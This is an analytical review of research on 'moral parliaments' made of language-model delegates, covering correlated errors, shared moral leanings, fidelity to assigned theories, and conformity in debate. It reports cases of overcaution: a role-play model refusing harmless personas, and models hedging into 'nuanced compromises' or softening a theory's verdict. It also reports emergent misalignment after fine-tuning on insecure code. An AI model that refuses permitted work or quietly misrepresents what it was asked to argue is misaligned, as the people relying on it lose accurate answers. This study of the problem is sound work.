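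A bigger problem is that the study defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 or 0. Subtracting the same outcome from both models' forecasts is enough to make their errors move together. Suppose two forecasters give numbers unrelated to each other or to events, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, on questions of which half turn out "yes". The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and each set of forecasts a variance of 0.04, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25/(0.25 + 0.04), or about 0.86, which is higher than for any pair in the study. Spiro notes that correlations between human forecasters are typically 0.1 to 0.3, but takes this range from earlier literature rather than measuring it on the same questions.

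The high correlations therefore don't establish that the three models think alike. A better test would compare their forecasts separately for questions that turned out "yes" and those that turned out "no", because independence given the truth has to hold within each group. The direction of the errors is stronger evidence, since all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. Delegates with that bias would all overestimate how likely events are, including the disasters or benefits that decide a utilitarian calculation.

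### Shared leanings on moral questions

Without an answer key, researchers look at which actions models choose and which reasons they give. Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological framework, sorts moral concerns into six kinds: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, used GPT-4o to write 1,079 dilemmas, each with six possible actions, one per foundation. They gave the dilemmas to models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini families. When the models could choose among all six actions, they most often chose the ones representing care and fairness and rarely chose the ones representing sanctity or loyalty.

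The leaning depended on the form of the question. GPT-4o seldom picked the sanctity option from a list, but agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone. Llama-3-70b often picked the authority option from a list, but rejected it when it was presented alone. The same delegates might therefore show different biases when a parliament votes on one motion at a time than when it chooses among several.

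Some of the pattern may also come from the test itself. GPT-4o wrote and graded the dilemmas, and Jotautaitė and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to produce equally compelling options for all six foundations. A model that rejects a weak appeal to sanctity might accept a stronger one. The study also collected no human answers to these dilemmas, so it provides better evidence of how similar the models are to each other than of how much they differ from people.

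Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, compared models with people on the same cases. They collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe something they did and ask whether they were in the wrong. They rewrote the posts to disguise their origin, then asked each model for as many verdicts on each dilemma as people had given, about 32 on average, each with a short rationale. Thirty-two answers from one model are much like the votes of 32 same-model delegates who haven't discussed the case, except that the delegates would have moral theories to represent.

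The ten values that appeared most often in the models' rationales made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2% for people's top ten. Nine of the ten values were the same on both lists, so the models drew on familiar values but went beyond them much less often than people did. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. The gap was smaller when measured by the variety of values within each dilemma, where the models scored 0.46 and people 0.57, with 1 meaning that all values appear equally often. Some narrowing was expected because each human rationale came from a different person, but a parliament that fills its seats with one model risks losing that same variety.

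On dilemmas where nearly all people agreed, the models agreed with them. Where people split almost evenly, the share of "acceptable" verdicts from the GPT models differed from the human share by 34 percentage points on average. For an even human split, a gap of that size means the model gives the same verdict, usually "acceptable", in 84 runs out of 100. Mixing the models helped only slightly. A council that drew each verdict from a randomly chosen model had an average gap of 22 points over all dilemmas, compared with 23 for OpenAI's o1 alone.

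The models did better when Russo and colleagues gave them sets of values sampled from the human rationales. The top ten values fell to 51.3% of mentions, and the average gap in verdicts fell to 8 points. The narrow range is therefore at least partly a default, and the network can use other values when a prompt supplies them. This method had an advantage, however, because the values came from the same forum whose verdicts the models had to match.

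Language models do not always put care first. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 5,728 two-option dilemmas from Reddit advice forums to GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash. GPT-4o had labelled the main value behind each option, and the team grouped these labels into four broad values. When these values competed, all three models chose Benevolence & Connection least often and preferred Exploration & Growth to it.

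The cases and the value schemes differ enough to explain much of the conflict. Deciding whether to move to a city or stay near family is a different problem from choosing between fairness and loyalty. Chen and colleagues also place autonomy under Exploration & Growth, and autonomy was the most common value in the Reddit rationales that Russo's team studied. Chen and colleagues had no human choices for comparison. In both studies of choices, models from different companies lean the same way on the same material, though the direction changes with the material.

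In a legal study, *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and about 250 people for reasonable quantities in 25 situations, such as how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. Each model answered each question 20 times. On most questions, the models' answers clustered more tightly than people's did. Most of their answers about the landlord, for example, were exactly 24 hours. When asked how long the government may detain an immigrant before removal, the models gave more varied answers than people did, but their median was 90 days, compared with 10 for people. A check only for near-unanimity would have missed this strong shared leaning.

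We can't tell from these leanings which theory would lose votes in a parliament. Autonomy, care and well-being together make up 46% of the values in the models' rationales, and Kantians, care ethicists and utilitarians respectively appeal to them, so each delegate could defend the default verdict in its own theory's terms. To estimate excess agreement, we would need the models' default verdicts on cases where the theories are known to conflict, and none of these studies selected its cases that way.

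### Why models resemble one another

Spiro suggests three causes that could operate together: developers train on much of the same internet text, they use similar post-training, and their networks have similar designs. Delegates from one base model also share the same weights. If the shared text is the main cause, buying delegates from several companies will remove little of the dependence. If post-training is the cause, developers might produce more varied delegates from one base model by training copies of it differently.

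Spiro offers some evidence that the models inherited their bias from text. On questions that closed before ChatGPT appeared, Metaculus forecasters overestimated "yes" most in the same subject areas as the models later did, with a correlation of 0.87, and they can't have learned this bias from ChatGPT. But the comparison covers only five subject areas, and for later questions the correlation was −0.28. Jotautaitė and colleagues likewise attribute the models' moral profile to Western training data, but they don't test this explanation.

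On post-training, Kim and colleagues cite Wu and others (2024), who found that code written by a language model varies less than the code it was trained on, and that models trained on human feedback lose more variety. That finding concerns variety within one model, so it doesn't establish that post-training pushes different models towards the same answers.

Kohli's panel suggests that sharing a developer makes two models' errors only slightly more correlated. The error correlation was 0.437 for two OpenAI models and 0.435 for two Meta models, compared with an average of 0.389 for pairs from different developers. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.603. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the remaining seven were equivalent to 1.93 independent votes, fewer than for the full panel of nine. The gap between same-developer and other pairs was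 larger on the chatbot answers, at 0.109, but the panel contained only two same-developer pairs.

Direct descent seems to matter much more. The models Kim and colleagues compared include two from Meta, one of which adds the ability to read images to a related language model. When both were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 did so 99.9% of the time, though Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated relationship between them. Buyers therefore can't rely on brand names to choose independent delegates.

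All of this evidence is observational. Models from one company tend to share data, design and post-training, and the regressions can't fully separate the effects of each. But any of these possible causes would make the errors of delegates built from one base model more alike. Before any role instructions, their errors are probably more alike than those of Kohli's mixed panel, so 0.391 is better read as a low estimate for them than as a typical one.

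### Several copies of one model

One result seems to contradict this. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, had single models answer the same set of questions up to 100 times and found no detectable dependence when each answer was drawn independently. Whether the contradiction is real depends on which answers Ali compared.

Ali tested whether answer sheets from one model differ in which groups of questions they get right, as sheets from students with different gaps in their knowledge would. The test correlates every pair of questions across the sheets and takes the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix, which measures the strongest common pattern. For N questions and K sheets, chance alone produces eigenvalues up to about (1 + √(N/K))². For Llama-3-8B, with 173 questions and 100 sheets, this limit is 5.36, and the largest observed eigenvalue was 4.97.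 All 12 runs with independent draws stayed below their limits.

The test could still miss small clusters of linked questions. In simulations, it detected a planted link among nine questions at most a quarter of the time, so it might miss a model that reasoned differently about a few animal cases from one run to the next.

More importantly, the test takes each question's pass rate, the share of sheets that answer it correctly, as given. If a model has a 10% chance of getting a question right, so does every copy, and a majority of nine copies will be right less than once in a thousand votes. Ali's test would find nothing unusual in that. It would also find nothing wrong with the nine voters who shared a blind spot in the earlier example, because they voted independently once the question was fixed. For copies of one model, the correlation between errors that matters for voting is

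r = Var(f) / (m(1 − m)),

where f is the pass rate of a question and m is the average pass rate. It is zero only if every question has the same pass rate. If the model always answers a given question the same way, r is 1 and a thousand copies are worth one vote.

Ali doesn't report r, but the counts allow a rough estimate. The test leaves out questions that a model gets right less than 5% or more than 95% of the time. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, that removed 457 of 500 general-knowledge questions. If the model's average accuracy lay between 35% and 73%, the range Ali found across 24 models on the same questions, then r was at least about 0.67, and nine copies would have counted as at most 1.4 independent votes. The same calculation gives a minimum of about 0.4 for Llama-3-8B and no useful minimum for SmolLM2-1.7B, whose answers varied much more. These models are old and small,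 and the questions test facts rather than moral judgment, but the figures measure copies of a single network, unlike those from the mixed panels.

The way someone runs the copies can also link their answers from one question to the next. When Ali used the same random seed (the number that fixes a model's random choices) for a whole sheet of questions, the answers on that sheet drifted towards the same letters. When all the questions on a sheet came with the same worked examples, Llama-3-8B tended to copy the letters of the example answers. Llama-3.2-1B answered "A" in 81% of its replies, whatever the question. A Kantian and a utilitarian delegate with that habit would both back the first motion on the list. Larger models have this habit less, though in the study by Chen and colleagues about 7.5% of choices still changed when the two options swapped places.

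Moral delegates have no pass rate in Ali's sense, because a contested case may have no agreed answer, but the same arithmetic applies to the share of runs that return the default verdict. If a model returns the verdict "acceptable" in 84 runs out of 100, the majority of nine copies will return it over 99% of the time. Adding more delegates raises that percentage further. Instructions to represent different theories could prevent this, but only if they change the 84% by different amounts for different delegates.

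## How far role instructions change a delegate's judgment and refusals

A role instruction changes a model's vocabulary much more easily than its moral verdicts. A chatbot told to be a Kantian can write about duties and universal laws while giving the same verdict as before, and readers may believe they have heard from a Kantian. Even a real change in the verdict rate can be too small to matter. Suppose a model calls an act acceptable in 84% of runs, and role instructions lower that to 75% for a Kantian delegate and raise it to 90% for a utilitarian one. If a developer runs each delegate nine times and takes the majority verdict, both will still call the act acceptable at least 95% of the time.

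Most experiments on this question assign personas with an age, nationality and political ideology but no moral theory. Two of the largest used the same 131 disputes, and their results seem at first to contradict each other.

### Personas with politics but no moral theory

In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave each of eight language models 1,144 personas, each combining 26 attributes such as occupation, religion, hobbies and political ideology. The models read people's accounts of their conflicts with others and rated on a five-point scale whether the writer or the others were in the wrong.

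Political ideology explained between 0.2% and 0.5% of the variance in these ratings, depending on the model. These figures may overstate its influence, because four ideology labels assigned at random to the 1,144 personas would explain about 0.26% of the variance on average (3 divided by 1,143). The figure was 0.2% or 0.3% for six of the eight models, so ideology had no visible effect on their ratings.

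The models differed much more in how many of the five ratings they used. Xiao and colleagues measured this with an index that is 1 when all personas give the same rating and 5 when they use all the ratings equally. Qwen3-4B, a small model, averaged 1.20, and its personas all gave the same rating on 17 of the 131 disputes. CoSER-Llama-8B, which has extra training on literary characters, averaged 4.27. That spread could be noise rather than diversity of opinion, since ideology explained only 0.3% of the variance in this model's ratings too, and ratings picked at random would also score close to 5. Telling opinion from noise would require asking each persona the same question several times. The team did this for the personas' written self-introductions but reports no such check for the moral ratings.

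The study also found that training a model to play characters narrowed its population of personas on a personality questionnaire, but not on the moral disputes. On the questionnaire, the index fell from 3.36 for Llama-3.1-8B to 1.36 for CoSER-Llama-8B, which is built from it, while on the disputes it rose from 2.99 to 4.27. A second family of models showed the same contrast after the same kind of training, though its moral index rose only from 1.83 to 1.95. These results therefore give no direct reason to expect that training moral delegates would make their verdicts more alike.

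The ideology result is hard to interpret for two reasons. First, the study has no human answers broken down by ideology for these disputes, so ideology might have only a small effect on people's judgments too. People may disagree about who behaved badly at a wedding, for example, for reasons unrelated to politics. Second, the prompt tells the model to let the persona shape all its judgments, but then describes the model as "an impartial, third-person observer" of the dispute. That description may be there only to stop the model from identifying with the author, but a model could reasonably interpret it as a request to set the persona's values aside.

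*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that personas affected how models assigned blame in 131 disputes. The researchers gave 500 personas, each with six attributes, to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-235B. The models rated each dispute from 1, which put all the blame on the person who described it, to 5, which put it on the others. The researchers had chosen disputes that divided people, with an average human score at the midpoint of 3. Ideology and personality had the strongest effects. Authoritarian-right personas blamed the person describing the dispute most and libertarian-left personas least, which fits research on human conservatives and liberals.

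But the personas' judgments varied around the model's own default. GPT-4o without a persona averaged 2.86, slightly on the side of blaming the author, and every group of personas it played also averaged below 3. The same was true of Claude and Llama, but not of Qwen3-235B. An average over 131 disputes can hide reversals on single ones, and there must have been some, because Liu and colleagues later staged debates between personas that had started on opposite sides. Still, no ideology, age group or nationality brought the average back to the one from human judgments.

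The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because an effect can be statistically clear and very small. If two equally large groups differ by a seventh of a standard deviation, group membership explains only about 0.5% of the variance, yet a study with 65,500 ratings per model (500 personas times 131 disputes) would easily detect the difference. The models in the second study were also mostly larger, and each persona had six attributes that could influence the ratings instead of 26.

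The number of attributes in a persona may itself matter. In *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues (2026) compared the internal activity that different personas produce in a model. When they described personas only by age and gender, the average distance between them was 14.38 in one large model. Adding education, decision style and background reduced that distance, by about 60% for the richest descriptions. The team also checked whether groups of people who disagree strongly in the Moral Machine, a large survey about whom a self-driving car should spare, stayed far apart when a model played them. For Llama-3.2-90B the correlation was about −0.30, so groups that disagreed more tended, if anything, to be closer together when the model played them.

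Designers who give a delegate a biography to make it more convincing risk weakening the effect of its assigned moral theory. The deontologist Hoon Park from the classroom study has a degree subject and a background, and these details may reduce the influence of his Kantianism on the verdict. In contrast, nearly everything in Zohny's long instruction files concerns the theory or role itself.

Personas are an imperfect stand-in for delegates. An ideology doesn't determine who is to blame in a family quarrel, so a persona study has no correct answer against which to score a conservative persona. A moral theory often does imply a verdict, so instructions to apply one should have larger effects than persona instructions. It would also be harder to excuse a delegate whose verdicts they didn't affect at all.

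### Verdicts under a named theory

Few studies directly test fidelity. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models and found only 13 that tested whether users can steer a model towards a different moral outlook, for example with a prompt. It also points out that a model's understanding of moral concepts does not predict whether it will act on them.

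*Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Zhou and others (2024) showed that models can understand and follow deontology and utilitarianism when given instructions specific to the theory. The most thorough check on reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), for which 53 experts in moral philosophy listed points that a good answer should make or avoid. One part has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories, and tells the model which theory to use. Another language model then scores the answer on the points it covers, weighted by importance.

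Averaged over the models tested, the scores were 65.9% for Kantian deontology, 64.8% for utilitarianism, 58.0% for virtue ethics and 56.7% for contractarianism, which grounds morality in agreements that self-interested people would make. The gaps between models were much larger. On virtue ethics, Qwen3-235B scored 74.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 27.9%. Part of this gap may be an artefact, because the scores draw on the models' working notes, and companies such as Google publish only summaries of these. But if differences of this size are real, one theory could be represented much better than another in a parliament where both have the same number of seats.

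These scores measure how well a delegate reasons, not which verdict it reaches. In a check on the main part of the benchmark, experts wrote essays defending opposite conclusions about the same 30 cases, and both sets scored almost equally (0.53 and 0.55). This is a strength in a test of reasoning, but it means that a delegate in a parliament with a high score might have argued well, in its theory's own terms, for the wrong side.

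The clearest evidence that instructions to follow a moral theory change a model's verdicts comes from how *MoralReason* labelled its 680 scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4 chose between two actions in each scenario, first as a utilitarian, then as a deontologist, then as a virtue ethicist, with instructions and worked examples for each theory. The three roles disagreed in 171 scenarios, about a quarter. In one, a wounded enemy soldier can't fight now but will soon be able to. The model chose to kill him as a utilitarian and refused in the other two roles. Some of the 171 disagreements may be random if each role answered only once, but the same model can evidently give opposing verdicts under different role instructions.

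In the other 509 scenarios, all three roles agreed. *MoralReason* treats Claude's answers as the definition of what each theory supports, which would mean that the theories agree on 75% of such cases. But those answers come from one network in three roles, so the roles may agree in some scenarios where the theories don't. Philosophers could check this at modest cost by labelling a sample of the 509 scenarios for each theory without seeing Claude's answers. Any scenario on which their labels differed between theories would be a case of agreement that the theories don't support.

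In Zohny's ventilator panels, one character stayed in its assigned role and another may not have. In the second debate, the deontologist voted against the winning lottery and for a rule that allocates each ventilator once. It objected that giving deprived patients and health workers extra lottery tickets denies people equal respect. A model that was only putting a fair-sounding compromise into Kantian language would be unlikely to object to the feature that makes the lottery sound fair. Zohny thinks the character may be more rigid than a human deontologist on a real committee.

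The consequentialist's change of vote is harder to defend. Its task was to compare rules by their effects, and the case, the options and the theory were identical in both debates. In the first debate, it expected reallocation to produce six to nine extra survivors, but in the second it put the gain at less than 2% of direct survivors. Even if all 58 patients lived, 2% would be about one person, so the two estimates can't both be right unless they covered different groups of patients. It also gave staff trauma as one reason for changing its vote, though it had concluded in the first debate that the benefit of reallocation outweighed the trauma by about six to one. Zohny notes that the character gave no data or assumptions that would let anyone check its calculations.

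The deontologist and the legal arbiter may have persuaded the utilitarian delegate, which would be a different failure from never having held the utilitarian view. But a theory that requires calculation leaves its delegate a lot of freedom when nobody supplies the numbers, and the base model's preferences can affect the delegate's estimates as easily as its principles. Kantian delegates have similar freedom in how they describe the rule behind an act. Giving every delegate the same factual estimates in advance would make it possible to check at least how faithfully the utilitarian delegate applies its theory.

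### Training delegates for their theories

If a prompt is too weak, developers can train a separate copy of the model for each theory. *MoralReason* did this with Qwen3-4B, using 119 of the scenarios on which Claude's three roles had disagreed. A copy earned 3 points for choosing the action labelled with its theory and lost 1 for choosing the other. It could earn up to 2 more for using words from a list associated with the theory, so part of the reward was for vocabulary alone. *MoralReason* then tested the copies on 50 other scenarios with a prompt that mentioned no theory, so any difference between the copies came from their weights and was a change in the default verdict.

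The utilitarian copy's score rose from 0.207 to 0.964, and the deontological copy's from 0.207 to 0.657. The virtue-ethical copy never improved on its starting score of 0.586. These numbers look like fidelity rates but they are not. For each theory f, the team first calculated s(f), the share of cases in which the model chose the action labelled with that theory, and then converted the shares into scores that add up to 1:

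score(f) = exp(s(f)/τ) / Σ exp(s(g)/τ),

where the sum runs over all three theories g, and τ is a constant that controls how strongly the formula exaggerates differences. The utilitarian copy scored 0.014 for deontology. Since the shares lie between 0 and 1, a gap as wide as 0.964 to 0.014 is possible only if τ is below about 0.24. With τ at 0.1, for example, the copy would need to match the utilitarian label only 42 percentage points more often than the deontological one. That would still be a large effect, but a parliament needs to know s(f), because s(f) is the delegate's fidelity (as judged by Claude's labels).

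The team also reports each copy's best score on the test scenarios at any point during training. The deontological copy peaked halfway through and then declined, so its score of 0.657 is probably somewhat inflated. With only 50 scenarios, a few different verdicts would change the result noticeably.

A more basic limitation is that the delegates learned Claude's interpretation of each theory. If Claude's version of deontology is too lenient, the delegate trained on it is too, even though another company made that delegate's base model. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) avoids this problem by specifying an agent's values as a utility function, computing the choice that maximises it, and fine-tuning GPT-4o on those choices. But this method requires someone to write the theory as a utility function and the case as a game with known payoffs, and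 few of the cases that a parliament would discuss come in that form.

Training for one purpose can also damage a model's ability to play roles. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned four models on code and then had each answer a questionnaire about moral values as 100 personas, ten times per question. Training on insecure code made the answers extreme and unstable. Harmless training on secure code had a milder form of the same effect. The personas' robustness, which is the inverse of the spread between repeated answers, fell by 60% on average, meaning that the spread grew to two and a half times its former size. The share of GPT-4o's answers at either end of the scale rose from 19% to 48%.

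Most of the unstable answers after harmless training varied by only one point on a six-point scale, and gentler training on sound medical advice reduced robustness by only 26% in two Qwen models, one of which had also been in the code experiment. Costa and Vicente did not train any model on a moral theory, so the size of the effect on a Kantian copy is unclear. A utilitarian copy is the bigger concern because its training data would include choices such as killing the wounded soldier. If training on these choices has the same effect as training on other harmful content, the delegate might become erratic or malicious instead of utilitarian. Repeating each question ten times, as this study did, would reveal the instability but not whether the delegate had stayed faithful.

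### Three ways to withhold a verdict

Post-training teaches models to decline some requests. A delegate that refuses the same requests as the rest of the chamber can fail to represent its theory by abstaining openly, leaving an option unmentioned, or presenting a milder version of the theory as the real one.

Abstention is the easiest form of refusal to see, and its effect on the vote is easy to calculate. Suppose three theories have 50, 30 and 20 delegates, and each theory supports a different option. If the second theory's 30 delegates abstain, the first theory's option gets 50 of the remaining 70 votes, or 71%, and the third theory's gets 29%. The person who set up the parliament still has 30% credence in the second theory, but the result is the same as if they had divided that 30% between the other two in proportion to their size.

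The loss affects more than the lottery odds. The largest group used to hold exactly half the seats, so it had to offer other delegates something to be sure of a majority. It now has a majority on its own and, under a plurality rule, can ignore everyone else. The third theory's delegates have lost their only possible partner against the largest group.

A softened theory can distort the result more than an abstention, as the same chamber shows:

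| What the 30 delegates do | First theory's option | Second theory's option | Third theory's option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as their theory requires | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Abstain | 71% | 0% | 29% |
| Soften towards the first theory | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Soften towards the third theory | 50% | 0% | 50% |

Abstentions are also visible in the result, so readers can see that 30 votes are missing and ask why. In the last two rows, however, all 100 delegates have voted, and the transcript may contain a fluent utilitarian or Kantian argument for a verdict that the theory rejects.

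A delegate may abstain because its theory is indifferent between the options or because it is unwilling to state what the theory implies. The No Pork delegates in Kira's parliament have no preference between the linguine and the curry, so they could properly abstain if the pie were off the menu. A parliament should therefore ask an abstaining delegate which reason applies. If the theory is indifferent, it makes sense to divide the remaining votes among the others, but if the delegate is unwilling to answer for its theory, doing so transfers the theory's influence to its rivals.

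An option that no delegate proposes is harder to notice than a refusal, because it never reaches the ballot. In one *MoralReason* scenario, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die. The prompt lists two options, to assist or to refuse, so a delegate has to deal with both. Suppose instead that the delegates must draft the options themselves, and that the base model avoids suggesting assisted suicide. The options might then be better pain relief, a talk with her doctors and a second opinion. Even if every delegate voted faithfully according to its theory, the vote would not show that one theory's preferred act was missing.

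The fixed options in Zohny's panels caused the opposite problem. Several characters proposed improvements, such as a longer ventilator trial before reassessing a patient, but nobody could vote for these proposals. Letting delegates add options to a list written by people, but not remove any, would protect against both problems.

Softening is the most difficult to diagnose, because moral theories can have moderate conclusions. A consequentialist delegate that opposes taking ventilators from patients may have been softened by training, or it may have thought harder about public trust. One way to find out is to add to the case that reallocation would cause no lawsuits, no loss of trust and no lasting harm to staff. A sincere consequentialist should then go back to the rule that saves more lives. A delegate that keeps finding new drawbacks as each one is ruled out is more likely to be defending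 a verdict it would have given in any role.

### Evidence on refusals and inaction

There is little evidence on how often delegates refuse under an assigned role. Xiao and colleagues give two examples from HER-32B, a model trained for role-play. It declined to introduce itself as a person with an intellectual disability, citing policies against demeaning portrayals of vulnerable groups. It also declined to play an accountant, partly because the profile listed no education and partly because a neurotic, disagreeable person supposedly didn't suit the profession. The team had deliberately kept such unusual combinations because some accountants are neurotic and disagreeable. Xiao and colleagues don't report how frequent these refusals were, and the refusals occurred when the model had to describe itself, not judge a case. They show that a character's identity can trigger a trained refusal before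 the character has said anything. A developer should check for this in a delegate whose theory has an unpleasant reputation.

A related tendency appears when models are given no theory. *MoReBench* found that Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 often surveyed the considerations with detachment in their working notes and recommended a "nuanced compromise" without saying what to do. The models in that study satisfied about four in five of the experts' criteria on avoiding harmful or illegal advice, but fewer than half of those on logical reasoning. A delegate with this habit would compromise before the parliament began bargaining. Bargaining works only if each delegate starts with what its theory actually requires, because otherwise nobody knows what it has given up.

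Training may also have left models with general biases about acting. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) argue in *Large Language Models Show Amplified Cognitive Biases in Moral Decision-Making* that models exaggerate biases found in people. Omission bias would matter most in a parliament. It is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by failing to act. Some deontologists defend a version of this distinction, but standard utilitarians reject it because they think only outcomes count. If training gave the base model an omission bias, it would push utilitarian delegates away from their theory, while many deontological delegates would still appear faithful to theirs.

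Zohny's ballots are consistent with this pattern but are far from proving it. Over the two debates, ten of the 12 votes went to rules that the panels understood to forbid taking a ventilator from one patient to save another. But the Catholic bioethicist, the deontologist and the legal arbiter had their own reasons to oppose withdrawal, and a disability-rights advocate might well fear it too. The consequentialist's vote is again the informative one, and it went to a different side in each debate.

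A better test would describe the same choice in two ways. In one version, ventilators stay with their current patients unless the committee moves them. In the other, ventilators pass automatically to the patients with the best prospects unless the committee intervenes. Each allocation would lead to the same deaths, survivors and side effects in both versions, so a utilitarian delegate should favour the same allocation both times. If it instead favours whichever allocation happens without intervention, it has an omission bias, whatever reasons it gives.

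Excess agreement would not reveal such a bias when the theories agree and all the delegates depart from them in the same way. In another *MoralReason* scenario, a police officer faces an armed abuser who ignores orders and is about to kill his victim. Claude labeled shooting as the right choice under all three theories. Suppose every delegate in a parliament was reluctant to endorse a shooting and voted to keep giving orders. Excess agreement would be zero because the delegates would agree no more than the theories do, even though their vote would lead to the victim's death.

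### Refusal as a deliberate limit

A developer could object that some shared refusals are there for good reason. Real constitutions forbid certain laws whatever the majority, and nobody concludes that legislators have therefore failed to represent the voters. The utilitarian delegates in the 2023 proposal might have wanted to replace humanity with digital minds. If they held 40% of the seats and bargaining failed, a lottery would give that option a 40% chance. A refusal shared by every delegate rules the option out, and many people would want an AI agent to have such a limit even if they gave utilitarianism a good deal of credence. On this view, it would be perverse to build more independent delegates so that one of them might be willing to propose human extinction.

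This argument gives good reason to limit what a parliament may decide, but less reason to rely on the delegates' trained refusals to impose the limits. A constitution is public, and it restricts legislation without preventing members from saying what they or their voters want. The equivalent here would be a written rule that removes certain acts from the ballot but still lets delegates report accurately that their theory supports one of them. The person relying on the parliament would then learn that the limit and the theory conflict, which is worth knowing if they put 30% credence in the theory.

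The rule should also let a theory's delegates vote for another option when the limit forbids their first choice. In the chamber split 50, 30 and 20 among three theories, suppose the limit forbids the second theory's first choice, and its next choice is the third theory's option. If its delegates can vote for that option, the votes split 50 to 50. If they can only refuse, the first theory's option gets 71% of the votes cast and the third's gets 29%. The limit forbids the same act in both cases, so it can't justify the difference.

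The defence that a shared refusal is a safeguard does not extend to questions where the limit itself is in dispute. Suppose a hospital consults a panel of six delegates to learn what several moral theories imply about assisted dying. If the base model won't endorse assisted dying in any role, the panel's answer was fixed before the hospital asked, so it doesn't show what those theories imply. The hospital might still be right to adopt a ban, for legal reasons or because it distrusts its own judgment, but it should record the ban as its own choice rather than as the panel's finding.

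Many trained refusals would fail these conditions because nobody decided on them in the relevant sense. HER-32B's refusal to play a bad-tempered accountant protects no one. An omission bias is even further from a constitutional limit. A limit specifies the acts it forbids, so people can debate whether those are the right ones, whereas an omission bias favours inaction generally, including in cases like the police officer's, where inaction harms the person the officer came to protect.

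## How delegates influence one another in discussion

Suppose the role instructions work, so a Kantian delegate and a utilitarian delegate begin with different verdicts. After they read each other's arguments, one of them may change its answer for a good reason. The utilitarian may learn that a policy would save fewer lives than it thought, or the Kantian may notice that it has misread its own theory. Either may also give way on one motion in return for support on another. But a delegate may give way only because the others disagree with it, in which case its theory loses votes and gains nothing in return.

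One way to tell a bargain from a surrender is to ask the delegate afterwards what its theory requires. After a bargain, its vote has changed but its answer has not. If its answer has moved towards the other delegates' views, and no new fact or argument explains the change, the delegate no longer represents its theory. Zohny's consequentialist may be an example, since both its vote and its estimate of the lives at stake differed between the two debates.

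### One round of debate

Most experiments on debate between language models follow the same procedure. Each agent first answers the question alone. It then receives the question again, along with its own previous answer and the other agents' responses, and answers again. All the agents update at once, so each reads the others' messages from the round before. After a fixed number of rounds, a majority vote over the last answers determines the group's answer.

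An agent's second answer may differ from its first even if nobody has influenced it. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, gave exam questions to five copies of GPT-4o and looked at the 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed. When the copies reconsidered these questions without seeing one another's answers, 37% of the answers changed. The wording of the request also matters. In a smaller test, 8.8% of answers changed when the team asked the model to answer again, and 16.7% when the team told it to reconsider.

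A study of debate needs a reflection control, a comparison run in which the delegates reconsider as often as in the debate but never see one another's answers. Only the difference between the two runs can be attributed to discussion. Without the control, a researcher who saw a third of the delegates change their verdicts might conclude that they had persuaded one another, when many would have changed anyway.

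### Counting one source several times

An agent that reads the others' messages has to decide how much they are worth. In 2024, Andrew Estornell and Yang Liu gave a Bayesian account of this step. The agent weighs rival views of the question, and each message multiplies the weight of a view according to how likely that message would be if the view were right. For two views, A and B, and n messages,

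new odds of A = old odds of A × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ,

where L₁ is the probability of the first message if A is right, divided by its probability if B is right, and so on. Multiplying in this way is correct only if the messages are independent once the right view is fixed, which is also what Condorcet's theorem assumes about votes.

A Kantian delegate might be 50% confident that its theory lets a doctor keep silent about a diagnosis. Two other Kantian delegates then say that it does. If the first delegate doubles its odds after each message, they go from 1:1 to 4:1, and its confidence rises to 80%. But if both messages rest on the same source, such as what the base model learned about Kant in pretraining, the second was predictable from the first. Together they justify doubling the odds only once, to 2:1, or 67%. Nine such messages would raise the delegate's odds to 512:1, or 99.8%, while the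 evidence would still support only 67%.

Even 67% may be too high. The delegate reading the messages comes from the same base model, so its starting odds already reflect the shared source, and further messages from that source should hardly change them. If delegates do multiply their odds with each message, as the account describes, discussion will make a chamber of copies nearly certain of whichever view most of them held at the start.

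When a person is unsure of an answer, it is reasonable to move towards three independent colleagues who agree. Delegates may be applying the same rule to their copies, which is a mistake because the copies' judgments are not independent. Post-training may instead have made the delegates agreeable, and the transcript would look the same in either case.

### Three copies of one model

*Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on discussion between identical models. For each of three small open models (Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-E4B), three copies debated 2,400 questions for three rounds, with a reflection control. A third of the questions concern knowledge and reasoning, a third values and moral judgment, and a third safety and refusal. Debates on 600 of the questions continued for twelve rounds.

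The moral questions include 220 trade-offs with no official answer. One asks whether a school should group pupils by ability if this raises average results but widens the gap between the strongest and weakest. Most of the refusal questions ask the agent to choose between options such as "assist" and "refuse", so they test its stated choice, not whether it would carry out the request. None of the agents had a moral theory to represent.

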